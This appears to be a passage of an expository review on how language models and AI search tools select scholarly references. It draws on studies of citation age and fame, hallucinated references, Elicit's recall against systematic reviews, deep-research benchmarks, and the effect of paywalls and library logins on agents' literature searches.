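To study such differences, the researchers used another model to label each sentence by how it used the citation. Supporting citations back up the paper's claims or methods, contrasting citations refer to a rival method or conflicting result, and the rest only mention earlier work. Three people labelled 90 of the sentences, and the model agreed with the majority label on 73% of them.

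The age difference was largest for contrasting citations. The authors' contrasting citations were 2.25 years old on average, newer than their supporting or mentioning ones, and the models' were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than that, depending on the model. When Liu and colleagues repeated the labelling with a different model, the differences were 1.5 to 3.1 years, although for one of the six models the difference was no longer largest for contrasting citations.

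This comparison is less closely matched than the design suggests, because the authors and the model often contrasted their work with others' in different sentences of the same paper. When the authors had written a contrasting sentence, the models' replacement was also contrasting only 35% to 51% of the time. Some of the age difference could therefore come from the models disagreeing with older work in other parts of the paper.

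The training cutoff is a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues chose papers published after the models' training text ended, so that no model could have memorized the removed citations. Those papers could therefore cite recent work that the models had never seen.

Consider a model that would choose exactly as people do, except that it doesn't know anything published after its cutoff. If a share *q* of people's references are newer than the cutoff, the model must choose from the remaining 1 − *q*. The median of its references then falls at the point where a share

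*q* + (1 − *q*)/2 = (1 + *q*)/2

of people's references are younger. In a slow field *q* might be 5%, and the model's median moves only from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile of people's reference ages. If *q* is 62%, as it would be for papers on reward models with a cutoff two years earlier, it moves to the 81st percentile. A model with no taste for old work would look strongly attached to it. This should affect contrasting citations most, because authors usually compare their system with the newest rivals.

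Liu and colleagues checked for this by looking only at cited works from before 2024, which all six models could have known. The age difference was still 0.4 to 1.0 years larger for contrasting citations than for the others, so the cutoff doesn't explain the whole pattern. But those figures compare contrasting citations with the rest, so they don't show how much of the 1.6 to 3.3 year gap for contrasting citations remains once recent works are excluded.

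To keep only real references, the team also looked up each one in Dimensions, a database of publications, first by its identifier and then by title, and dropped those it couldn't find.

| Source of references | Found in Dimensions |
|---|---|
| The papers' authors | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.6% |
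| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.5% |

In a sample of 100 missing references from GPT-5.1, 21 were real papers with correct titles that the matching had missed, 51 were real works with garbled titles, and 28 were invented. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, 73 of 100 were invented.

A model that found real papers only for certain kinds of sentence could distort the comparison, so Liu and colleagues repeated it on the 12,556 sentences for which the original authors and all six models each had at least one matched reference. The contrasting gap was still 2.6 years for GPT-5.1 and 3.1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. This check compares all the models on the same sentences, but still leaves out references that failed to match. If those had mostly recent dates, as in Xu and colleagues' test, dropping them made the models' choices look older than they would in the full lists.

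The study shows that models working from memory are a poor source of the latest rival work in a fast-moving field, not that they generally prefer older papers. This weakness is the opposite of the one that would keep a model from citing a 1959 report. Fame was again a stronger pattern than age. Most of the models' supporting citations went to papers cited several times as often as the authors' choices, with a ratio of 4.45 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 3.59 for GPT-5.1. For contrasting citations, the ratio was much smaller, and for two models it was below one.

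### Scientists who started using models

The tests so far gave models no search and no human editor. Kusumegi and colleagues studied what happened in practice, using two different methods.

For the first, they had records of 246 million views and downloads on arXiv, showing whether a reader had arrived from Google or from Microsoft's Bing. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chat assistant based on GPT-4 to Bing. The researchers measured how the papers that Bing users opened changed after the launch, and subtracted the change among Google users over the same period:

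effect = (Bing after − Bing before) − (Google after − Google before)

This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a surge of new papers on a popular subject. The median age of the papers fell by 0.18 years, or about two months, relative to Google. Bing users also opened books at a 26.3% higher rate and chose papers with fewer citations.

The subtraction doesn't remove changes that affected only Bing. The launch drew a lot of attention, and people who switched to Bing to try a new AI product may well have been more interested in new research than Bing's existing users were. The comparison also includes everyone who arrived from Bing, whether or not they had used the chat assistant.

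The other method was to examine what scientists cited. Kusumegi and colleagues collected 2.1 million preprints from arXiv, the biology server bioRxiv and the social science server SSRN, dated from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI writing, they measured how often each word appeared in abstracts from before 2023, then had GPT-3.5 rewrite those abstracts and measured again. They counted an abstract from after ChatGPT's release as AI-assisted if its words were similar enough to those in the rewritten abstracts. They treated an author as an AI adopter from the first such abstract onwards, and compared the change in what adopters cited with the change for similar authors who had not adopted AI.

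After adoption, the median age of authors' references fell by 0.379 years, or about four and a half months, relative to the comparison group. The fall was 0.436 years on arXiv, 0.222 on bioRxiv and 0.422 on SSRN. Adopters cited 11.9% more books, though the increase on SSRN was too small to distinguish from chance. The works they cited had received 2.3% fewer citations.

Kusumegi and colleagues say that this doesn't prove that models caused the change. Their method detects polished prose in an abstract, and a scientist can have a model polish an abstract without asking it for references. The method misses people who heavily rewrite a model's text, and it can't identify which co-author used the model. A false positive counts a non-user as an adopter for the rest of the study. Authors might also start using a model at the same time as something else changes, such as a new student joining them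 or a move into a busier subject, and that change could itself lead them to cite newer work.

Some of these errors would make the measured effect too small. If only a fifth of the adopters used models to find literature and the others cited as before, an average fall of 0.379 years would mean a fall of about 1.9 years for that fifth. Nobody knows the proportion, so the effect on people who search with AI could be several times the published figure. It could also be zero if the change had another cause.

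*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), a newer comparison, supports the finding that references have become more varied. AI-assisted papers had longer reference lists, covering a wider range of subjects, than other papers from the same period. The paper cautions that such lists can include more loosely relevant citations.

This does not necessarily contradict the memory tests, in which models strongly preferred famous papers. A model that searches can return a paper it has never memorized, and a scientist can ignore suggestions that are too obvious to be useful. The scientists' references shifted by a few months and a few per cent, while the papers that models chose unaided were often cited several times as much as those people chose. Even if everyone in the study had used a model to look for literature, most of their references could still have come from their own reading.

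The data end in June 2024, before deep-research tools arrived, so they provide little evidence about assistants that search for and choose studies themselves. These assistants can have their own biases. For instance, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, found that models ranked passages higher when the researchers gave them recent dates. But assistants may not all lean the same way. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), three tools reviewed the same 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings thunderstorms to north-west Europe. The articles' median publication year was 2015. Among the articles each tool cited, it was 2012 for OpenAI's Codex, 2016 for Google's NotebookLM and 2017 for Anthropic's Claude.

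## Elicit tested against four finished reviews

Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, tested Elicit, an AI research assistant for systematic reviews. They could trace where it had lost each study because they could download every candidate paper, including those it had rejected. Elicit began in a non-profit laboratory and is now a company that sells the assistant. In early 2025 it searched about 126 million papers from Semantic Scholar, a free index built by the Allen Institute for AI.

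Lau and Golder chose four recent reviews. Two were Golder's own, one on the harms of vaping for people under 25 and one on the cost-effectiveness of programmes that UK local authorities could run to get people exercising. The other two came from Cochrane, an organization known for rigorous reviews of medical evidence. One covered drugs that widen the blood vessels of women having fertility treatment, and the other covered the choice between implants and a patient's own tissue for breast reconstruction.

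For each review, Lau and Golder typed its question into Elicit Pro, the subscription version, as a single query. Elicit compared the query with the titles and abstracts in its index and kept the 500 most relevant papers. It then proposed screening criteria, which Lau and Golder edited to match those of the original review. These edits did not change the list of 500. Elicit checked each paper against each criterion, combined the results into a score, and included the papers that scored above a threshold it had set itself. When it included a paper not in the original review, Lau and Golder asked the review's authors whether the paper was eligible.

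| Review | Elicit's recall | Original search's recall | Elicit's precision | Original search's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaping | 27.6% | 96.6% | 42.1% | 14.7% |
| Physical activity | 25.5% | 98.0% | 43.3% | 1.03% |
| Fertility treatment | 69.2% | 92.3% | 46.2% | 13.8% |
| Breast reconstruction | 35.6% | 91.1% | 35.6% | 0.65% |
| Mean | 39.5% | 94.5% | 41.8% | 7.55% |

A search for a systematic review should have a recall of at least 90%, so Lau and Golder concluded that Elicit could not replace the usual database searches. They thought its high precision made it useful for a quick first look at a topic.

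The precision figures aren't directly comparable, though. For the original searches, precision is the share of eligible studies among all the records people had to screen, while for Elicit it is the share among the papers left after its own screening. Before screening, Elicit's four lists of 500 contained 104 studies from the original reviews and 11 other eligible ones, so their precision was at least 115/2,000, or 5.75%. That is slightly lower than the original searches' precision, so Elicit's advantage was that it also did the screening.

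The 94.5% recall for the original searches is also generous, because Lau and Golder counted a study as missed only if Elicit had found it, which leaves out studies that both missed. As a rough check, the original reviews contained 70 of the 81 eligible papers that Elicit included, or 86%. If those 81 were a random sample of all the eligible studies, 86% would estimate the original searches' true recall. If both methods tended to find the same easy studies, the true figure would be lower. Elicit's recall is far lower than the original searches' in either case.

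### Where the missing studies went

The four reviews had included 195 studies. Elicit included 70 of them and missed 125. Some of the missed studies were not in Semantic Scholar, some were there but did not make the list of 500, and the rest made the list but failed Elicit's screening.

| Review | In the review | Not in Semantic Scholar | In Semantic Scholar, not in the 500 | Screened out | Included |
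|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaping | 56 | 5 | 26 | 11 | 14 |
| Physical activity | 50 | 5 | 22 | 11 | 12 |
| Fertility treatment | 48 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 32 |
| Breast reconstruction | 41 | 0 | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| All | 195 | 15 | 76 | 34 | 70 |

Of the 125 studies Elicit missed, 15 (12%) were not in its index, 76 (61%) were lost to ranking and the 500-paper limit, and 34 (27%) were lost in screening. The first two groups, 91 studies in total, never reached the candidate lists. With perfect ranking and screening, Elicit could have included 180 of the 195 studies from the same index, a recall of 92%.

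A few of the 76 may really be coverage problems. Lau and Golder checked whether each study was in Semantic Scholar, but Elicit searches its own copy, and Elicit says on its help page that it removes incomplete records. A study with an incomplete record could therefore be in Semantic Scholar but missing from Elicit's copy.

Paywalls don't explain most of the 76 missed studies either, since 51 were open access. Lau and Golder don't report how many of the studies Elicit found were open access, so we can't compare its recall for open and paywalled papers. All 22 studies missed from the physical activity review were open access, compared with only 7 of the 21 missed from the breast reconstruction review.

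The size of the human searches helps show whether Elicit missed studies because of poor ranking or because of the 500-paper limit. The vaping team had screened only 381 records and found all 56 of its studies. Elicit's 500 candidates included just 25 of those, so the limit was not the main problem. The team did have an advantage, because it was looking for systematic reviews and mainly searched KSR Evidence, a database of them. The physical activity and breast reconstruction teams had screened 4,868 and 6,308 records. Elicit would have had to rank papers extremely well to match them with 500 candidates, so the limit probably did make it miss studies for those two reviews.

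Lau and Golder used one query per review, while a librarian combines many terms and searches several databases. The physical activity team searched fifteen databases. Several differently worded questions might have found more of the 76, but Lau and Golder didn't test this.

### Screening on incomplete information

Many of the 34 studies that Elicit screened out had abstracts that left something unclear. It rejected vaping reviews because the participants' ages were uncertain, and physical activity studies because their abstracts did not make clear that they were about the UK. It rejected three more because of "significant uncertainty regarding publication year". Human reviewers normally keep a doubtful study at this stage and read the full paper.

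Elicit was also inconsistent. It included nine physical activity studies from before 2015 even though the criteria ruled them out. It listed one study twice, scored the copies 4.1 and 4.8, and included only the second. In the breast reconstruction test, it rejected an eligible study with a score of 4.8 but included others with the same score.

These results are much worse than the company's own. In March 2025, Elicit reported that its screening kept 93.6% of the relevant papers from 58 published reviews. In Lau and Golder's test, it kept 70 (67%) of the 104 relevant papers that reached the candidate lists. Elicit blamed half of its errors on badly generated criteria, but Lau and Golder had corrected the criteria by hand. The company used a language model to pick out relevant papers from each review and did not collect all of them, so its sample may have contained fewer borderline cases.

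### Studies that the original searches missed

Elicit also found 11 eligible studies not in the original reviews. Four were randomized trials for the fertility review, and none were in MEDLINE or Embase, another large medical database. One of the two additional vaping reviews was a report, and the other was not in any of the four databases the team had searched.

The team missed the additional physical activity study for a different reason. PsycINFO, a psychology database the team had searched, listed the study, and it matched most of the search terms, but the team's standard filter for economic studies removed it. Elicit matches by meaning and uses no such filter. The other four studies were on breast reconstruction.

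An open index such as Semantic Scholar can help with poorly indexed work because it includes many journals that the selective medical databases leave out, and an assistant searches all of them at once. Elicit cites a 2025 study by Rajit and colleagues, who looked for 1,249 papers from clinical guidelines. Semantic Scholar had 98.3% of them and PubMed had 93.0%.

Elicit also included three vaping reviews that were not available in English. Golder's review did not accept these, so Lau and Golder counted them as errors. If all three were otherwise eligible and the review had accepted them, Elicit's precision for vaping would have been 19/38, or 50%, instead of 42.1%.

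Lau and Golder's results offer little evidence about old studies. The vaping and physical activity reviews covered only work from 2015 on, and Lau and Golder don't break down the misses in any of the reviews by year or language. They suggest that later research look for bias in the types of studies that Elicit includes.

### What an open index holds for an old paper

Elicit chose its candidates by title and abstract, which disadvantaged old papers without abstracts, such as the 1959 hexamethonium article. It may also have dropped some of these papers because their records were incomplete, though the company doesn't define "incomplete". Its corpus leaves out books and dissertations.

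Other records have lost their abstracts in the last few years because publishers asked for their removal. The best-documented case is OpenAlex, another large free index and now one of Elicit's sources. In November 2022 it removed the abstracts of articles published by Springer Nature that were not open access. One of its developers explained in *Springer-Nature journals missing abstracts?* (2023), a discussion on its mailing list, that most of these abstracts had come from Microsoft Academic Graph, an older index, and lacked an open licence.

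Elsevier's abstracts followed in November 2024. *More open abstracts?* (Kramer, 2024) estimated that OpenAlex would lose about 1.1 million abstracts of paywalled Elsevier articles from 2022–2024, and up to 11.5 million from all years. By that estimate, around 90% of the abstracts at risk were for articles published before 2022. People can still read these abstracts for free on the publisher's website.

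A year later, OpenAlex had abstracts for only 22.5% of Elsevier's articles from 2022–2024, down from 82% before the removal (Library Learning Space, 2025). OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) reported the repair of a fault that had kept about 3 million other abstracts out of its search service, but these were all from 2024–2026, so the repair did nothing for old papers. Even when OpenAlex has an abstract, the stored text may be faulty, as Kim (2026) found in *One in Eight OpenAlex Abstracts Has Integrity Issues*.

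Less is public about Semantic Scholar, which Elicit and a similar assistant, Undermind, both used. In *Blogpost comparing abstract coverage in Crossref and OpenAlex* (2024), a mailing-list discussion of Kramer's findings, the librarian Aaron Tay reported that both tools had begun to show notices that they could not display some abstracts at the owner's request. He had seen this only with Springer and Elsevier articles. A tool might still be able to search an abstract it cannot display, but Undermind's developers said they were missing some Springer abstracts entirely.

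This could have contributed to Lau and Golder's results, since they ran their searches a few months later. If the publishers withheld only the abstracts of paywalled articles, as they did with OpenAlex, that would explain at most 25 of the 76 studies that were in Semantic Scholar but missing from Elicit's lists.

The problem remains. Webster (2026), a retired university librarian, writes in *Scholarly AI Search Shortcomings and the Need for Better Metadata* that Semantic Scholar has improved some records using full text under agreements with publishers, but that most of its information still comes from titles and abstracts.

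### Chatbots and deep-research tools

Elicit did badly compared with the human searches but well compared with earlier AI tools. Bernard and colleagues, whose work Lau and Golder discuss, tested Elicit in April 2023, and it found only 3 of the 17 studies in a published review. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed tests of general models and chatbots such as ChatGPT. Searches using these tools missed 68% to 96% of the relevant studies (median 91%). In one test, the AI tools took 5 to 57 minutes to design their searches, while people took 644 minutes.

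The range is less authoritative than it sounds. It comes from only three studies, none of which tested Elicit, and Clark and colleagues last searched for evidence in January 2025. They also judged most of the 19 studies in their whole review to have a high or unclear risk of bias, partly because many had tested a tool on only one review or on a few chosen for convenience.

Newer deep-research tools have also missed most of the papers on experts' lists. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven tools the topics of 72 highly cited surveys about language models and counted how many of each survey's papers each tool found. The surveys cited 3,815 papers in total in their classifications of the field.

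| Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 20.92% | 29.29% |
| Gemini | 15.23% | 18.92% |
| Grok | 12.82% | 29.35% |
| Perplexity | 6.61% | 7.47% |
| DeepSeek | 4.61% | 14.26% |
| Qwen | 4.35% | 7.83% |
| Doubao | 3.15% | 3.83% |

When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with three newer tools, the best recall was 25.14%. These tools improved recall mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision.

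Age, language and paywalls can't explain much of this, because papers about language models are mostly recent, in English and free to read. In 119 of the 504 original runs, the tool even found the survey the test was based on, which contained the reference list it needed to reproduce.

High recall is also harder to reach on these surveys than on a systematic review. A Cochrane team tries to include every study that meets its criteria, while a survey writer picks papers to illustrate a field, and another expert might reasonably pick others. The tools also listed too few papers to do very well. The average survey had 53 papers, and o3 found 11 of them. Its precision implies that it listed roughly 38 papers per survey, so it could not have found more than about 72% even if every paper it listed had been a match.

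### How Elicit measured 95% recall

In May 2026, Elicit announced that a single search by meaning had found 95% of the studies included in 888 Cochrane reviews. That figure covers only the search, so it should be compared with the 53% of studies (104 of 195) that reached Elicit's lists of 500 in Lau and Golder's test.

Elicit has changed since that test. It now searches PubMed and OpenAlex as well as Semantic Scholar, lets users add keyword searches, and can gather up to 40,000 papers for one review. Shahid Ahmad of Elicit told users of the earlier version that it did not fully replace database searching.

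*Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a November 2026 conference abstract by staff of Elicit and the drug company Pfizer, explains how the 95% was measured. Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues used the title of each Cochrane review as the query and checked how many of its included studies the search returned. They averaged recall across reviews, so a review with two studies counted as much as one with eighty. The test covered 888 reviews and 7,532 studies, or about 8.5 studies per review.

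They tested screening on smaller sets of reviews, where Elicit kept 96.9% of the eligible papers when it read abstracts and 99.5% when it read full texts. If all three rates held for the same review, it would include about 92% of the eligible studies (0.95 × 0.969 × 0.995), which would meet the 90% standard that Lau and Golder applied.

The abstract does not give the number of papers each search returned, and recall depends heavily on that number. In another test, from July 2026, Elicit ran 5,486 biomedical questions for which experts had already picked out enough papers to support an answer. On average, Elicit's first 10 results included 39.0% of those papers, its first 50 included 60.3%, and its first 200 included 70.8%. Semantic Scholar's own search reached 53.5% at 200 results, and Google Scholar reached 50.2%.

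The experts had chosen all those papers from PubMed, which Elicit now searches. Most of the 29% missing from the first 200 results were therefore probably in its index but ranked too low, as in Lau and Golder's test. A user willing to screen thousands of results might still find them, but they won't be found by someone who asks for a quick report or by an AI agent that reads only the first page of results.

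The 95% figure also covers only studies with a working DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for a paper. Most journal articles now have one, including many old ones that publishers registered later. Theses, unpublished reports and articles in small regional journals often don't. Requiring a DOI let Tang and colleagues match studies reliably, but it excluded much of the literature that assistants are most likely to miss.

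Suppose 20% of a review's studies had no DOI, and the search found 30% of those and 95% of the rest. Overall recall would be 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 30%, or 82%, and the recall ratio for studies without a DOI would be 30% ÷ 95%, or about 0.32.

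## The Spanish plume search: paywalls, page scans and a library login

A DOI takes a tool to an article's page on the publisher's site, which may offer only an abstract and a price. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026), Mya Poe of Northeastern University and Dylan Dryer of the University of Maine argued that paywalls give AI-written literature reviews a "missing middle". These reviews cite a handful of founding works from the 1980s and early 1990s and a cluster of very recent ones, but little from the mid-1990s to the early 2020s. According to Academica's summary of the essay, *Gen AI’s production of “missing-middle” literature reviews harms research*, they think a review with this gap can't show how a field developed and so can't properly inform new research.

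The explanation is plausible. A model can often name a classic from memory, and many recent papers are free to read. A paywalled paper from 2008 may have neither advantage. But people also tend to cite classics and recent work, so a gap in one reference list doesn't prove that a tool missed anything. To check whether it did, you would need a list of all the papers it should have found.

### Five tools and 102 known articles

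Abdullah Al Kalbani, David Schultz and colleagues already had a list of articles that use the term "Spanish plume" for their November 2026 study, *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* Schultz and two co-authors had compiled it for a 2025 review of how scientists use the term. They searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the journals of the American and Royal Meteorological Societies for the exact phrase, and collected 102 peer-reviewed articles from 1968 to 2023. Four are specifically about the plume, 14 others rely on it in their argument, and the remaining 84 mention it in passing.

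This search was harder than most because the tools had to find the phrase "Spanish plume", which often appears only in the body of an article about something else. Web of Science, which searches titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar, which searches full text, returned 183.

In July and August 2026, Al Kalbani and colleagues gave the same prompt to two coding agents (Codex and Claude Code) and three deep-research tools. In it, they listed the places to search, asked for as many articles as possible and required evidence that each one contained the phrase.

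| Tool | Model | Found, of 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 |
| Claude (web) | Claude Opus 5 | 7 |
| At least one tool | | 57 |

Every article the tools named exists, which is a big improvement on models writing references from memory. Both of OpenAI's tools did far better than either of Anthropic's. This doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI's model is better at searching, because some websites allowed one company's software and blocked the other's.

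The tools found recent articles more often.

| Published | In the review | Found by at least one tool | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1995 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 1995–2019 | 71 | 34 | 48% |
| 2020 or later | 27 | 21 | 78% |

Recall for the middle period was 0.62 times recall for the recent one, or (34/71) ÷ (21/27). The true figure could be higher, because Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16. If the 19 unnamed articles were all from the middle period and no other tool had found them, recall for that period would rise to 75% and the gap would almost disappear. That is very unlikely, because the tools' results overlapped a lot.

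The tools found two of the four articles from before 1995, both classics: Carlson and Ludlam's 1968 paper, which first described the mechanism, and Morris's 1986 paper, which popularized the name. This fits Poe and Dryer's description, but four articles are too few to say much about the oldest work. The middle period was thin rather than missing, at least for someone who combined five tools. Someone using only Claude Code would have found 5 of the 57 articles from 2000 to 2019.

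### The same agents with a university login

If paywalls cause the gap, a subscription should close it. Al Kalbani and colleagues ran each coding agent twice with the same prompt. Before the first run, they cleared the browser's cookies so the agent had no university session. Before the second, Al Kalbani signed in to the University of Manchester's subscriptions, and the agent used the same browser.

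The results by period are below. The study gives percentages for the oldest and newest articles, and the other figures follow from its totals.

| Published | In the review | Codex, no login | Codex, login | Claude Code, no login | Claude Code, login |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 18 | 5 (28%) | 13 (72%) | 1 (6%) | 7 (39%) |
| 2000–2019 | 57 | 21 (37%) | 49 (86%) | 5 (9%) | 47 (82%) |
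| 2020 or later | 27 | 16 (59%) | 20 (74%) | 9 (33%) | 25 (93%) |
| All | 102 | 42 (41%) | 82 (80%) | 15 (15%) | 79 (77%) |

This is good evidence for Poe and Dryer's explanation. Both agents went from finding fewer than half of the 2000–2019 articles to finding more than four fifths, and Codex ended up with higher recall for that period than for the newest work.

The ratio of Codex's recall for articles from before 2000 to its recall for those from 2020 on rose from 0.47 to 0.98, so its age gap nearly disappeared. Claude Code's ratio rose from 0.17 to only 0.42.

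Access can't fully explain what the agents still missed. With the Manchester login, Codex found 13 of the 18 oldest articles and Claude Code found seven, so Claude Code missed at least six that Codex got through the same subscriptions. Among the newest articles, Codex missed at least five that Claude Code found. The agents may have worded their searches differently, opened different files or stopped searching at different points. Some of the difference could also be due to chance, because each agent ran only once under each condition.

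Logging in gave the agents the university's subscriptions and also got them past websites that had blocked them as bots. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free a year after publication, so all 11 of its articles in the review were free by 2026. Claude Code found none of them before login because the society's site blocked its automated requests. Codex, which the site did not block, found eight.

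Claude Code's jump from 15 articles to 79 therefore probably overstates the value of the subscriptions. Most of the gain for both agents came from journals on the publisher Wiley's platform, which holds 62 of the 102 articles. Codex went from 21 of these to 53, and Claude Code from 12 to 53. The Wiley results don't separate the two effects either, since a login can change both what a site charges for and whom it lets in. A follow-up could label each article as free or paywalled and compare the gains, because any improvement on the free articles would have to come from something other than the subscription.

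### Refused requests, abstracts and page scans

Refusals can stop an agent from finding papers as well as reading them. Google Scholar interrupted Codex with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors, and cut off Claude Code after 15 results. This was a serious loss for this task because Google Scholar was the index that could find the phrase in the body of an article. Neither agent could use Web of Science without a subscription, but a subscription would have helped only a little because Web of Science had just 11 results.

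Searching only abstracts causes problems in other topics too. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026) cites work by de Vries, van Smeden and Groenwold, which concluded that searches of titles, abstracts and keywords may miss too many studies. Even a tool that can get past every paywall can miss a relevant article if the text it searches doesn't show that the article is relevant.

The barrier most directly tied to age involves one journal, *Weather*, which supplied 35 of the 102 articles. Wiley publishes it for the Royal Meteorological Society. For issues before about 2005, Wiley's website has a record and reference list for each article but only scanned images of the pages, so a word search misses the phrase.

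Al Kalbani and colleagues report how many of the older articles the five tools found in *Weather* and in other journals. Subtracting those counts from the totals gives the number of newer articles found.

| Journal | Before 2005 | 2005 or later |
|---|---|---|
| *Weather* | 2 of 11 (18%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| All others | 7 of 11 (64%) | 37 of 56 (66%) |

Outside *Weather*, the tools found articles from before 2005 about as often as later ones. The ratio of pre-2005 recall to later recall is 0.96 for the other journals and 0.40 for *Weather*. The groups are small, and finding one more pre-2005 article in either would raise its recall by nine percentage points. Still, most of the pre-2005 articles' disadvantage in the overall results may come from how the publisher of *Weather* displays that journal, so it seems doubtful that the tools neglected old papers in general in this search.

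The scans made the search harder but not impossible. The researchers collected PDFs of all 102 articles, and every file had a text layer, so a tool that opens the PDF of an old *Weather* article can search it, despite some OCR errors. Codex must have reached some of these articles after login. At least seven of the 18 articles from before 2000 were in *Weather*, and Codex missed only five of the 18, so it found at least two from that journal. If Codex opened PDFs more often than Claude Code did, that could explain part of the difference between them on old work, but the published results don't settle this.

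Some paywalls restrict newer papers more than older ones. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after one year, so its newest are the hardest to read. An assistant without a subscription could therefore miss this month's paper in one journal and a 1998 paper in another because of paywalls rather than any bias in the model toward newer or older work.

A user can't see any of this in the final list of references. Al Kalbani and colleagues recommend searching with subscription access, checking the tool's log to see where sites blocked it, and running a separate search for older work. They also suggest checking whether a publisher is missing from the results. Before login, Claude Code had found nothing from five of the seven publisher groups in the review, and a user might easily have mistaken this for a lack of relevant papers.

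### With all 102 articles in hand

In the next stage of the study, the researchers removed the access problem by giving PDFs of all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads. Each tool first built a database with a row for every article. All three recognized the 18 articles that discuss the plume in some depth, but they often mistook a passing mention for a real discussion. Claude Code did this for 34 of the 84 passing mentions, NotebookLM for 65 and Codex for 66.

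Each tool then wrote a synthesis. Codex cited 27 articles and leaned towards older work. Of the 14 articles that use the plume as part of their argument, it cited seven of the eight from before 2020 but only two of the six from 2020 on. Claude Code cited 79 articles, and the more recent an article was, the more likely the tool was to cite it. NotebookLM cited 41, favouring the oldest and the newest over those in between.

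NotebookLM's synthesis thus also had a mild missing middle, even though no paywall was involved. Readers who see this pattern in a finished review therefore can't conclude that the tool was unable to open the missing papers. Codex also switched between the two stages, from finding recent articles more often without a login to favoring older ones when everything was available.

All three tools cited the four articles that are specifically about the plume, including Carlson and Ludlam's from 1968, which defined it as warm, dry air above a moist layer. One of the syntheses still described the plume as warm and moist, repeating a mistake found in several later articles. The tool that wrote it had the original definition and cited its source, so neither better search nor a subscription would have prevented the error.

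Two experts scored the syntheses without knowing which tool had written each one. They found them largely accurate but lacking in insight, and said all three overstated the consensus in the literature. One expert had led the 2025 review and might have judged the syntheses by how closely they matched it, but the other had no part in it and made similar criticisms. The prompt may partly explain the lack of insight, since it contained many rules against unsupported claims and didn't ask for interpretation.

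The study covers only one topic. The models may also have trained on the 2025 review, which came out more than a year before the test. Such training would have helped them find the articles, so it can't explain their low recall without a login.

### Free papers in deep-research reports

Most other evidence on paywalls comes from looking at what deep-research tools cite. For *Deep research and open access* (2025), Wheeler asked Gemini for a report on measuring stress in police officers and sorted its 77 sources. There were 39 peer-reviewed papers that were free to read, 23 free reports from governments and think tanks, and 5 other web pages. The remaining 10 were peer-reviewed papers, but Gemini seemed to have seen only their abstracts. Almost none of the sources came from major criminology journals. Wheeler thought that might be reasonable but did not know the subject well.

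OpenAI's tool used 32 web links for a report on gunshot detection. Three led to the personal website of Eric Piza, a researcher who posts his papers there, and two led to the National Institute of Justice, the US government's criminal justice research agency.

Whether Gemini's list shows a bias depends on how much of the relevant literature is free. Suppose a share *f* of the relevant papers is free, and a tool cites *P* paywalled papers and *F* free ones. The recall ratio for paywalled papers is

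(*P*/*F*) × *f*/(1 − *f*)

Wheeler's count of peer-reviewed papers gives *P* = 10 and *F* = 39. If half of the relevant papers are free, the ratio is 0.26, a severe bias, but if 80% are free, it is 1.03, which means no bias. Wheeler didn't have a list of the relevant papers, so we can't tell from the count which case is true.

Jacques and colleagues examined three companies' deep-research tools more formally in *Open access, generative artificial intelligence, and the criminology evidence base*. Some of the tools wrote plausible reports with unreliable citations, while others drew mostly on papers and reports that were free to read. Jacques and colleagues conclude that these tools are more likely to ignore paywalled research. The login test supports this conclusion more strongly because the same agents searched for the same articles with and without access.

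Wingfield and Wingfield (2025) argue in *The hidden cost of open access* that AI systems depend almost exclusively on open-access literature, so papers in subscription journals will lose readers and citations. Many journals charge authors to make a paper free to read. In South Africa, where Wingfield and Wingfield work, the fee for a leading international journal is often more than 40,000 to 60,000 rand, or about a quarter to a third of a full-cost national doctoral bursary, which is 175,000 rand a year. If assistants favour free papers, authors who can't afford these fees will be at a disadvantage.

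"Almost exclusively" is too strong for tools that search the web, though the concern about fees is reasonable. Gemini cited ten papers from what seemed to be their abstracts, which are usually free. Tools can also miss papers that are free to read. Claude Code missed all 11 of the American Meteorological Society's free articles, and Elicit missed many open-access studies. Researchers can also make their papers free more cheaply. Wheeler advises them to post their manuscripts publicly, preferably as ordinary web pages, which made up 59 of Gemini's 77 sources.

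Wingfield and Wingfield also want libraries to negotiate licences that let AI systems read the journals the libraries pay for. Publishers have begun to sell these licences. Wingfield and Wingfield want developers to disclose when an answer uses only open-access sources.

### Licensed access for assistants

Many of the new services use the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic released in 2024 for connecting AI programs to outside data sources. Tay explains its appeal to publishers in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Servers*. Companies such as Elicit want to build a central index of everything, but publishers worry that their text will end up in training data. With a connector, the full text stays on the publisher's servers, and the assistant sends a query and gets back what it needs to answer.

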